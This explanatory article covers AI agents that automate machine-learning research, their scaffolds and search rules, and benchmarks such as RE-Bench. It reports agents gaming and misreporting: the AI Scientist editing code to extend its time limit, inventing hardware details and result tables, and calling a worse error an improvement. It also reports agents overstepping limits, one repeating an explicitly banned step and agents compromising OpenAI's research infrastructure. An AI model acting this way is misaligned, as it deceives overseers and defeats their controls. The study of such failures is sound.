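# AI agents that carry out machine-learning research, and the benchmarks that measure them

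## What parts of machine-learning research can an agent take over?

A research agent is a language model combined with software, called the scaffold, that lets it carry out steps of a research project over many turns. The agent reads files, writes and runs programs, looks at the output and picks the next step. The underlying model is usually a commercial one, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The scaffold connects to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and the user pays by the amount of text. Some underlying models have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them.

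Machine-learning programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) say they started with machine learning because its experiments mostly run on computers. Companies that build machine-learning models also have an interest in automating this research, because a system that can do it can help build its own successor. So far, agents have taken over some parts of a research project more than others.

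### One small project, from question to verdict

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program gives the model pieces of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and a learning-rate schedule changes that rate during training, usually from high to low. Suppose someone has an idea for a new schedule and wants to know whether it helps a small model.

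Finding out doesn't require a data centre. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's compact program nanochat trains a chat model from scratch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with about 1.4 billion parameters that takes roughly four hours to pre-train on four H100 graphics processors. During pre-training, which is the stage the new schedule applies to, the model learns to continue text, in this case about 6 billion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a paragraph but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful, either by supervised fine-tuning (more training, on examples of good answers) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well.

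The project starts with the choice of question, in this case to study learning-rate schedules rather than the data or the network's architecture. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented what it called the first system to cover every stage of research, and that system left the choice to its underlying model. Lu and colleagues supplied one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate, then prompted the model to propose about fifty more and score each for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. One proposal, similar to the example here, was to use a simple reinforcement-learning method to adjust a small language model's learning rate during training. The experiment gave good results, but Lu and colleagues still thought the method was a bad fit for the problem.

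The next step is to search the literature to learn whether someone has tried the schedule before. The AI Scientist searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and dropped ideas that resembled existing work too closely. However, the underlying model judged the resemblance for its own ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 50 of its 52 ideas for language modelling as novel.

Designing the experiment takes care. The old and new schedules need the same model size, text and amount of computing, and each needs several runs from different random starting points, because otherwise identical runs differ slightly by chance. The text has to be split into three sets. The model learns from the training data. The validation data, which the model never learns from, are used to compare schedules during the project. But anyone who tries thirty schedules and keeps the best has partly picked the one that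 happened to suit the validation data. The test data therefore stay unused until the end, and the reported result should come from them.

After the design is settled, research execution consists of writing, running and debugging the code and tuning the settings. When a run crashed or timed out, the AI Scientist sent the error back to its coding assistant, which could try again up to four times. Even so, the system completed the experiments for only 20 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 52 language-modelling ideas.

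Agents in 2026 can do much more with a disappointing run. *Athanor* (2026), which presents a system for research on post-training, includes the log of an agent twelve hours into its work. The agent had set up a small program to watch the training log and wake it when a given event appeared. It then wrote a script to sort the unfinished answers of the model being trained, counting an answer as stuck in a loop if its tail compressed to under 15 per cent of its length. The loops appeared when the model always chose the most likely next token. The agent read the training library's code, wrote a replacement for the part that generates practice answers, and continued training. This is a single log chosen for display, so it shows what such an agent can do but not how often it does it.

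An agent analyzing the results has to determine whether the gap between the two schedules is larger than chance would produce. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents tuned nanochat to lower its validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The teams reached 0.9730 after 93 experiments, while a single agent's best result in 100 attempts was 0.9783. One of the seven changes the teams kept was to the fraction of the learning rate left at the end of the training schedule. Another only recalibrated the starting point against noise, which suggests how small these margins are. Agents have also made cruder mistakes in analysis, as when the AI Scientist of 2024 reported a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

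Agents can also fabricate details when they write up their research. The same system stated in one paper that it had used V100 processors, which was wrong, and it had no way of knowing which processors it had used. An early version sometimes invented a whole table of results when the prompt required experiments it had not run. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, instructs agents not to "generate any fake data".

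The last task is to judge the result, including whether the schedule would still help a model a hundred times larger and whether anyone would care. The AI Scientist gave this job to a language model too. On past conference submissions, its accept-or-reject decisions reached a balanced accuracy of 65 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing and 66 for human reviewers. Human reviewers agree so little with one another that matching them is a modest achievement. When Lu and colleagues examined one generated paper themselves, they found flaws that the automated reviewer had only partly caught.

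### Why execution came first

Execution has an advantage over the other stages because a program can check it. The code runs or crashes, and the validation score goes up or down, so an agent can get feedback without waiting for a person and try again many times. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed such systems and found the checks strongest in the middle of a project and weaker towards both ends. At the start, nobody can yet test whether an agent's idea is right, so a person or a model rates how new it looks. At the end, one language model often grades the work of another.

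A successful run also doesn't mean that the result has been verified. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 came with public code, but only 9 came with the random seeds or execution records an outsider would need to repeat a run.

AI companies' use of agents fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies how the company's researchers use coding agents, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. The amount of text is a crude measure, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also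 reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, makes nearly the same distinction. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in the judgement needed to choose goals. Both companies sell the agents they are rating, so what they concede about choosing goals may be more informative than what they claim about running experiments.

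### How a score can mislead

A grader turns an agent's output into a score. It can be a program, a list of criteria or another model. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) has 13 tasks, each with a description, some starter files and an evaluator that serves as the grader. For example, the agent might receive labelled pictures to learn from and a second set without labels. It writes its predictions for the second set to a file, and the evaluator compares them with the withheld labels. On most tasks the starter files include a simple working solution, the baseline, and an agent succeeds if it beats the baseline by at least 10 per cent.

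This works only while the answers stay hidden. Leakage occurs when the available material reveals test answers, directly or indirectly. For example, some of the AI Scientist's changes to a small language model let information about later tokens into the input, so the model was predicting text it had in effect already seen, and its improved scores were meaningless. In the learning-rate project, a few documents that appear in both the training and test sets would also make the scores misleading.

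Contamination occurs when the tasks or their solutions were in the underlying model's training data. An agent may then recall an answer that it appears to work out. Huang and colleagues included recent tasks for this reason. Their best agent succeeded in all eight attempts at a well-known house-price task, but in only 0 to 25 per cent of attempts at recent challenges from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, and at a recent language-modelling problem. Contamination could produce such a gap, but the newer tasks were also harder, so the gap cannot be attributed to memory alone.

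In 2026, Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test for contamination on a newer version of their automated reviewer. Its balanced accuracy was 69 per cent on papers from years that its training data might have covered and 66 per cent on papers from the year after, so contamination had little effect, at least on this task.

Reward hacking is when an agent raises its score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. An agent told to lower the validation loss could train on the validation text or edit the script that computes the loss. In an early and fairly mild case, the AI Scientist sometimes responded to experiments that overran the time limit by trying to edit the code to extend the limit, instead of making the experiments faster.

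One defence is to prevent agents from changing the measurement. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents propose changes, edit code and submit experiments, but the evaluator determines the outcomes, which the agents can only read. Keeping agents within their limits has become harder as they have become more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

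### Three kinds of test

The tasks in benchmarks for research agents differ in kind. In the simplest, the agent has to improve a number, for example by bringing a training program's validation loss below 2.41 in four hours. MLAgentBench works this way, as do MLE-bench, which enters agents in 75 Kaggle competitions, and RE-Bench, which gives agents and human experts the same research-engineering problems under time limits. Anthropic gives each new Claude the code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Tests like this are easy to repeat and their results are hard to dispute, but they suit only questions that someone has already reduced to a number.

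Another kind of test has the agent reproduce a known result. For the learning-rate project, the agent would receive a published paper on the schedule and try to reproduce its table. CORE-Bench also supplies the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced roughly 20 per cent of results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Other benchmarks withhold the original code, which makes the task much harder. Reproduction covers more of the research pipeline than tuning does, but someone else has chosen the question, and the answer already exists.

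The remaining kind of test poses an open question, such as why the schedule helps and when it would stop helping. There is no stored answer for a program to check against, so people have to judge the response. One way to do this is to send the agent's paper to peer review. Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one of them scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, and the researchers had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage.

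Peer review is unreliable anyway. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. It proposes giving an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and having that paper's authors grade the result. This removes contamination and brings in reviewers who have spent months on the question, though they know that a machine wrote the paper and may prefer their own approach. In the first two trials, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

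### From model selection to research agents

Automation of this kind is older than language-model agents. Auto-WEKA (2013) searched for the best combination of learning algorithm and settings for a given dataset. Auto-sklearn (2015) did the same using results from earlier datasets, and from 2017 researchers extended automatic search to the layout of neural networks, as Ding and colleagues recount. All these programs searched among options that people had defined. In 2023, MLAgentBench let language models edit files and run any Python script they wrote, and its best agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of attempts. In 2024, The AI Scientist went from idea to finished manuscript for less than $15 a paper. By 2026, the agents in the trials by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for a single question. In September of that year, OpenAI announced that it had an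 automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once.

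## How does a scaffold turn a language model into an agent that runs experiments?

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't run a program or open a file by itself, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The scaffold makes up for this with a loop. It sends the model a description of the task and the current state of the project, and the model replies with reasoning and a command. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

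Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In the learning-rate project, the model might list the files on its first turn, open the training script on the second, change the schedule on the third and start a short run on the fourth. If the run crashes, the model reads the error message on the fifth turn and can try a fix.

A scaffold's tools are the commands it offers the model. Some scaffolds provide little more than a command line. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold with separate tools for revising code, running an experiment, looking up earlier results, replacing the current submission and excluding a result that the model suspects of leakage. The model decides which tool to use and when.

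### Memory, time and accumulated errors

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and training logs fill it quickly. Du and colleagues allow up to 3,000 steps and twelve hours per task. As the text approaches the limit, their scaffold replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones in full. The code and logs stay in files that the model can reopen. For a long piece of analysis, the scaffold starts a sub-agent with its own context window, which returns only a summary to the main model. Summaries lose details, and if a failed experiment drops out of the summary, the agent may well run it again.

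The model also can't measure time on its own. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a research agent from Meta, the scaffold reports how long each command took and stops any program that runs longer than nine hours. Other scaffolds put the time limit in the prompt. *DrugSAGE* (2026) reproduces a prompt template from AIRA-dojo, AIRA2's predecessor, adapted for predicting molecular properties. Under this template, the model must propose exactly one promising approach and write it as one script that finishes within a stated time.

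Errors accumulate over long runs because each step builds on the ones before it. An agent that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Agents do correct mistakes, at least when a crash reveals them. A bug that inflates the validation score is more harmful, because the higher score looks like progress and the agent keeps building on the bug.

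Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore took scoring away from the agent. They split the labelled data once, at random. The agent trains on 80 per cent, while the scaffold uses another 10 per cent, with hidden labels, to score candidates during the search and the last 10 per cent to pick the final one. With this arrangement, results kept improving as the search ran longer. The researchers concluded that the decline others had seen in long searches came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the data.

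### AIDE's tree of scripts

A scaffold can also avoid the long conversation. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats machine-learning engineering as a search for the program with the best score. Each candidate is a complete Python script, which an evaluator scores on a measure such as validation accuracy. The score depends only on the script, so the model doesn't need the full history of how the script was written.

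AIDE stores the scripts in a tree. Each node is a script with its score, and a link from parent to child means that the model made the child by changing the parent. The model has three ways of producing a script, called operators, and each has its own prompt:

- **Draft** asks for a short plan and a new script that carries it out.
- **Debug** supplies a broken script with its error log and asks for a repair that keeps the approach.
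- **Improve** supplies a working script and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score is due to that change.

The prompts also include a summary of earlier attempts with their scores, and a short preview of the data. They stay fairly short even when the tree holds a hundred scripts. A fixed rule, which the model has no say in, selects the operator and the parent:

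```
tree = empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    if the tree has fewer than D drafts:
        new = draft(task, summary of tree)
    else if a broken script is within the debugging limit:
        new = debug(broken script, its error log)
    else:
        new = improve(best working script, summary of tree)
    run new and record its score, or mark it as broken
    add new to the tree under its parent
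return the working script with the best score
```

The debugging limit caps how many repairs in a row AIDE attempts on one line of scripts. In the version that Zou, Lam and colleagues tested for *FML-bench* (2026), AIDE repairs a randomly chosen broken script with a set probability and otherwise improves the best script.

Suppose the task is to label pictures and *D* is 2. The scores in this example are invented.

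| Node | Parent | Operator | What the model does | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | draft | trains a small network from scratch | 0.71 |
| 2 | none | draft | adapts a network trained on other pictures | crashes |
| 3 | 2 | debug | corrects the picture size | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | improve | adds mirrored copies of the pictures | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4 | improve | changes the optimiser | 0.80 |

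After the two drafts, AIDE finds that node 2 is broken and repairs it, which produces node 3. Node 3 is now the best working script, so AIDE improves it and gets node 4. The next change produces node 5, which has a worse score. Node 5 stays in the tree, but the sixth step starts from node 4 again, and AIDE would return node 4 if the budget ran out now.

Node 1 will never get a child under this rule, because node 4 already beats it. The small network might have won after three more changes, but AIDE won't make them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. On an RE-Bench task to build an agent for programming contests, AIDE tended to repeat small patches instead of finding a new strategy.

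### Which script comes next

Search strategies differ mainly in how they choose which script to modify next. The simplest is hill climbing. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, keeps one current script and discards any change that doesn't improve the score. AIDE is nearly as greedy, but it starts with several drafts and uses some of its steps to repair broken scripts.

Monte Carlo tree search gives neglected branches a bonus. A common version, called UCT, starts at the top of the tree and picks the branch with the highest value of

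average score + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. It then makes the same choice inside that branch until it reaches a script to expand. In the example, counting only working scripts, node 1's branch has one visit and an average of 0.71, while the other has three visits and an average of 0.80. With *c* at 0.3 the values are 1.06 and 1.00, so the search returns to node 1 even though it has the lowest score. With *c* at zero it would stay in the better branch.

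Evolutionary search keeps a population of scripts and draws parents from it at random, with better scripts more likely to be picked. AIRA2 ranks its *N* scripts from best to worst and gives the script at rank *r* a probability proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1)^(1/*T*). For the four working scripts above and *T* = 1, node 4 has a 40 per cent chance, node 5 has 30, node 3 has 20 and node 1 has 10. Lowering *T* to 0.5 raises node 4's chance to 53 per cent and reduces node 1's to 3. Because the rule uses ranks instead of scores, it works the same way whether a task measures accuracy or an error in dollars.

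An evolutionary search can also give the model two parent scripts and ask it to combine them. Tree searches have started to do this too. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), MLEvolve replaces the tree with a graph so that it can combine scripts from distant branches.

It is less clear how much the strategy matters. Zou and colleagues compared six agents on 18 research tasks, giving each the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. They divided each agent's improvement over the baseline by the range of possible scores, or by the baseline's error on tasks with no worst possible score. The AI Scientist's second version, which uses a four-stage tree search, averaged 0.193, and the hill climber averaged 0.192. AIDE averaged 0.178, the evolutionary agent OpenEvolve averaged 0.151, and AIRA-dojo's Monte Carlo search tied for last at 0.132.

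Although the top agents nearly tied overall, the hill climber ranked first on tasks where small changes often raised the score and sixth of seven on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues built the seventh agent themselves. It climbs greedily until progress stops, then explores several branches. Its average of 0.208 was the highest by a small margin, but they designed it after studying the other agents on the same 18 tasks. They had also removed parts of each agent to make the comparison fair, so the original versions might rank differently.

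In AIRA-dojo's experiments, more elaborate search helped little as long as the operators stayed the same. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore changed the operators in AIRA2, making each one a small ReAct agent that can inspect the data, try a short run and fix its own errors before it submits a script. Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor, and each gets a new parent as soon as it finishes.

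### Purpose-built scaffolds and general coding agents

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for everyday programming. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and handles many tasks besides programming. None of them was made for machine-learning research, and they have no built-in rule for searching a tree of experiments, so the model has to decide when to abandon an approach.

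Strong models seem to do about as well in a general coding scaffold such as Codex or Claude Code as in a research scaffold. Du and colleagues ran several models in both kinds on the 22 Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench Lite and measured how often the result would have earned a medal. GPT-5.6 Sol earned one in 77.3 per cent of competitions in the research scaffold and 72.7 per cent in Codex. GLM-5.3 scored 72.7 per cent in the research scaffold and 77.3 per cent in Claude Code, and Kimi-K3 scored 72.7 per cent in both kinds. One competition is worth 4.5 points, so these differences amount to a single competition at most. MiniMax M3 dropped further, from 68.2 per cent in the research scaffold to 54.5 per cent in Codex. Like the coding scaffolds, the research scaffold in this comparison leaves decisions to the model, so the results don't show how a fixed search rule would have done.

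Weaker models may need more structure. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) presents CLIPPER, a scaffold for learning prediction rules that people can read. Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Haiku 4.5, had error rates 3 to 4 points higher in general coding agents than in CLIPPER. Inside CLIPPER, Flash-Lite performed about as well as the frontier agents for roughly $0.04 a run. But the small models that Du and colleagues tested showed no consistent pattern. One gained almost 8 points when moved to Claude Code, and another lost more than 10.

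For whole research projects, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared thin wrappers around general coding agents with FARS, a heavily engineered research system. Papers from Claude Code averaged 5.45 on an automated review scale, compared with 5.06 for FARS and 4.93 for Codex. Because FARS is closed, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from its scaffold and how much from its model. Most comparisons between Claude Code and Codex have the same problem, since each normally runs its own company's models. *Scientist World* (2026) accordingly treats a model and its scaffold as one unit. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested both coding agents against its own scaffold under matched conditions and found similar overall performance and bottlenecks.

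Other scaffolds divide the work among several agents. Some do this for speed, as AIRA2 does with its eight workers. Others give each agent a different job, so that one writes code and another checks it. A checker with a separate context may catch errors the writer missed, but the agents have to exchange messages, and this communication can fail.

### Three agents at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that ran more than 220 experiments in twelve weeks on two systems for Amazon's book recommendations. One represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books the same customers buy end up close together. It is scored by how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Experiments on this system took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The other sorts books into nested groups. Its experiments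 took 6 to 52 minutes and cost about 760 times less.

For the expensive system, Chandran and colleagues used three agents. The Researcher, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a complete training script from the current best script, summaries of recent experiments and a file of accumulated findings. The Code Fixer, on the larger Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the script before it runs to remove faults that could waste hours. The Criticizer, also on Opus, runs only when the best score has risen by less than 8 per cent over five experiments. It writes a few sentences directing the Researcher to a different part of the problem.

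The Code Fixer replaced a Reviewer that described faults but left the Researcher to repair them. In one campaign the Reviewer produced malformed messages 14 times in a row, and the Researcher put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times. On its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 faults in one script. One of these faults would have caused a job meant for eight GPUs to run on a single GPU for more than ten hours.

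The version that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks of working time found 3.79 per cent of next purchases. The Researcher alone reached 3.73 per cent when it could change only settings and architecture, and 4.17 per cent when it could rewrite the code. Adding the Code Fixer raised the figure to 5.48 per cent, and all three agents together reached 6.90 per cent.

These figures come from successive stages of one campaign, so the later stages also benefited from earlier discoveries, and no controlled comparison isolates that benefit. The 6.90 per cent, which gives the headline figure of 1.82 times the hand-tuned result, is the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18 per cent, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result. All the figures were calculated from past purchases, since live tests were still under way.

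Other teams may learn more from the failures than from the scores. In the expensive system, 18 per cent of experiments failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. In one run of the cheaper system, 11 of 30 experiments were lost because the evaluator kept timing out until a person stepped in. The agents also kept making small changes after an approach had stopped improving results, and chose experiments without weighing the likely gain against the cost. One agent spent ten experiments in a row on an idea that had almost no effect.

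Written instructions didn't reliably stop the agent from repeating mistakes. The cheaper system's instruction file explicitly banned training for 100 passes through the data, which earlier runs had shown to be harmful. The agent tried it at least six times anyway, each time justifying it by claiming that the circumstances had changed.

Chandran and colleagues call the last problem metric fixation. The cheaper system's score rewards groups of similar books. The agent found that it could raise the score by creating more groups, and it never questioned the score. Many of the deeper groups then contained only one book, which made them useless for browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added other measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three targets. They suspect that the targets conflict, in which case no agent could have met them all.

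They advise checking code before it runs when experiments are expensive, and undoing bad changes afterwards when experiments are cheap. This fits both of their systems, but two systems at one company are limited evidence for a general rule.

### Compute lost to repeated mistakes

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), a more controlled study, found a similar memory problem in tree search. Au, Acherjee and colleagues ran AIDE and ML-Master, an agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search, on nine tabular prediction tasks. Each agent used GPT-5-mini and had ten two-hour runs per task. In AIDE, 46 per cent of scripts hit a bug that had already appeared in the same run. When a script crashes, AIDE passes the error message only to the child it creates to repair that script, so other branches repeat the mistake.

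Au and colleagues added a shared list of bugs. After each crash, the scaffold adds a short note on what failed and, once another script succeeds, what worked instead. It includes the list in every later prompt. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8 per cent, and the share of scripts that ran without an error rose from 54.7 to 79.0 per cent. Without the list, 17 of AIDE's 90 runs ended with no valid submission; with it, none did. Results good enough for a gold medal rose from 22 to 38 for AIDE and from 18 to 29 for ML-Master.

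The repetition was severe in one rainfall-prediction run. AIDE's first script used a setting that the installed version of LightGBM, a decision-tree library, no longer accepted. Only two of the 74 scripts AIDE wrote in that run worked. With the shared list, 31 of 39 worked, and the agent had time to combine three models. Its test score rose from 0.875 to 0.952.

Au and colleagues also found that agents often stopped without tuning their settings, even with plenty of budget left. Instructions to tune improved AIDE's scores on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.388. That largest gain probably came mostly from preventing failed runs rather than from tuning. On that task, the original AIDE scored 0.969 in the six of ten runs that produced a submission. If the four failed runs count as zero, its average is 0.581, and adding 0.388 brings it back to 0.969. A related change, which rewarded tuning during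 the search, made ML-Master worse on some tasks by pushing it towards code that crashed.

Another change replaced the search rule with Thompson sampling. The scaffold keeps a probability distribution for how good each candidate is, draws a random value from each distribution and expands the candidate with the highest draw. Candidates with few trials have wide distributions, so they sometimes get the highest draw. When AIDE started from 20 drafts, Thompson sampling reduced the number of runs without a result from 33 of 90 to 15. However, ordinary AIDE, which starts from 5 drafts, had only 17 such runs in the bug-list experiment, so Thompson sampling may mainly have offset a problem that the extra drafts created.

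All of these experiments used a small model, because repeating them on a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. A stronger model might know the library better and crash less often, but it might still repeat itself. The Researcher that kept restoring a forbidden file operation at Amazon ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In a last test, Au and colleagues put a deliberately misleading analysis of the data into the agents' prompts. Using it should have lowered the agents' scores, but the scores barely changed. AIDE mentioned the false analysis in 21 per cent of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of input variables in 5 per cent. The scaffolds may partly explain this, since their standard prompts include an instruction not to explore the data.

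## How do agents compare with human experts given the same hours?

To tell whether agents are good by professional standards, someone has to give the same tasks to human experts, because comparing scaffolds shows only which agent does better. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark. They built seven environments and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

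### The seven environments

In each environment, the agent or expert gets a machine, a working but weak solution, and instructions for improving it. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with METR researcher Neev Parikh, sorts the tasks into three kinds: making a program faster, lowering a model's loss (its prediction error), and raising a success rate.

| Environment | Task | What counts |
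|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does | Runtime |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast graphics-processor program that computes running totals over a long list of numbers | Runtime |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model after METR scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens | Loss |
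| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best model size and training length for a much larger budget | Loss of the chosen design, and accuracy of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, using only a short list of permitted operations | Loss |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, into a useful chatbot | Win rate against other versions of GPT-2, with a language model as judge |
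| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of problems solved |

Each environment needs at most eight H100 GPUs. In six of the environments, the agent can check its score while it works. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the score stays hidden until the end, as it would for someone planning a training run too expensive to repeat.

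METR recruited its experts through its staff's professional contacts, its own hiring process and outreach to graduate students, and it paid more for better scores. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82 per cent of attempts, and matched or beat METR's strong reference solution in 24 per cent. So the tasks were hard but feasible in a working day. The other 18 per cent of attempts brought no improvement, a variation that is hidden when a chart shows "human expert" as a single line.

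### From seconds to a common scale

Some raw scores are in seconds and others are percentages or losses. To average them, METR converts each one with the formula

(score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means performance equal to the reference solution. Scores can go above 1.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that on Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent cut the runtime from the starting script's 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Using raw seconds, the agent's normalised score would be (47 − 300) / (94 − 300), or 1.23. But METR scores this task using the logarithm of the runtime, which gives (3.85 − 5.70) / (4.54 − 5.70), or about 1.6. Google DeepMind describes the same result as double the baseline, presumably because 47 is half of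 94.

Because the score uses the logarithm of the runtime, every halving is worth the same 0.6 points. This is reasonable for real speedups, since each further halving tends to be harder than the last. But the logarithm also removes the ceiling on scores, so one bogus result can dominate an average. A script that appeared to finish in one second would score 4.9, whereas with raw seconds even a script that finished instantly could score only 1.46.

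### Splitting the hours

An agent can spend its time budget on one long attempt or several short ones. Under best-of-k, it makes *k* independent attempts and only the best one counts. For example, a 32-hour budget could be split into 16 attempts of two hours each.

If one attempt in ten finds a clever solution, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts finds it is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10 per cent for one attempt, 34 per cent for four and 81 per cent for sixteen. The agent's average attempt is no better than before, but if it can see its own scores, it can submit the best attempt and discard the rest.

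METR scored human experts, like agents, by the best of several attempts. Its human result for 32 hours is the best score among four experts who each worked for eight hours. If all the environments were equally hard and 24 per cent of single attempts matched the reference solution, about 67 per cent of groups of four would include at least one match. Choosing the best attempt therefore raises human scores as well as agent scores, but a laboratory wouldn't normally use employees this way. One expert working for four days would keep what they learned on the first day and might well do better than the best of four experts new to the task, though METR didn't measure this.

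For budgets below eight hours, METR measured the experts' progress partway through their eight-hour attempts. This puts the experts at a disadvantage, because someone with eight hours has no reason to have a finished solution after two.

### The 2024 results

METR ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Modular, its own general-purpose scaffold, and OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, the tree search described in the previous section. It tried several ways of dividing the time budget into separate attempts, some as short as half an hour.

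With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The models tested are now long out of date, but for the next year or so these results led people to believe that research agents made quick progress at first and then ran out of ideas.

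The agents led early because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, while an expert new to a repository spends a good part of the first two hours reading it. The agents also had extensive knowledge of machine learning. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts who tried that task.

Extra time helped the agents less because they were bad at building on their own work. They often failed to react sensibly to new information or held on to a wrong assumption. Starting over can rescue an agent from a bad approach, but it also discards what the agent has learned, and each further attempt adds less. In the one-in-ten example, going from 16 attempts to 32 raises the chance of success only from 81 to 97 per cent. More attempts don't help at all if the task needs a clever solution that the agent would never find. The experts improved during the day,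 and four people are also more likely to produce different ideas than four runs of one model.

### Scores since then

In April 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 on five of the tasks, and it did worse than some other models. A commenter in the forum thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against concluding much from such a small sample.

Google DeepMind has since used RE-Bench to look for early signs that its models could automate AI research, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the procedure. The company leaves out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks, which need internet access, and uses METR's Modular scaffold with minimal changes. The model gets 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts.

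To estimate the result, the evaluators run the agent 24 times, repeatedly draw samples of 16 runs, and take the highest score in each sample. The spread of these highest scores gives the margin of error. For the Scaling Law Experiment, they use the average score instead, because the agent can't see its scores and so can't pick its best attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three tasks. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an overall average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer. The company still put the newer model below its alert threshold for machine-learning research. That threshold is meant to warn that a model is approaching the level at which it could fully automate the work of any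 Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, it relied on the assessment of 3.1 Pro and gave no new RE-Bench score.

An average of 1.27 means that the agent's best attempts beat METR's reference solutions, which most experts couldn't match in a day. It doesn't mean that the agent scored 27 per cent higher than people did. The agent's average should be compared with the best of four experts on the same five tasks, which would often be around 1 or higher too. I think agents are probably at roughly the same level as the experts of 2024 when both have 32 hours, where the experts once led by a factor of two.

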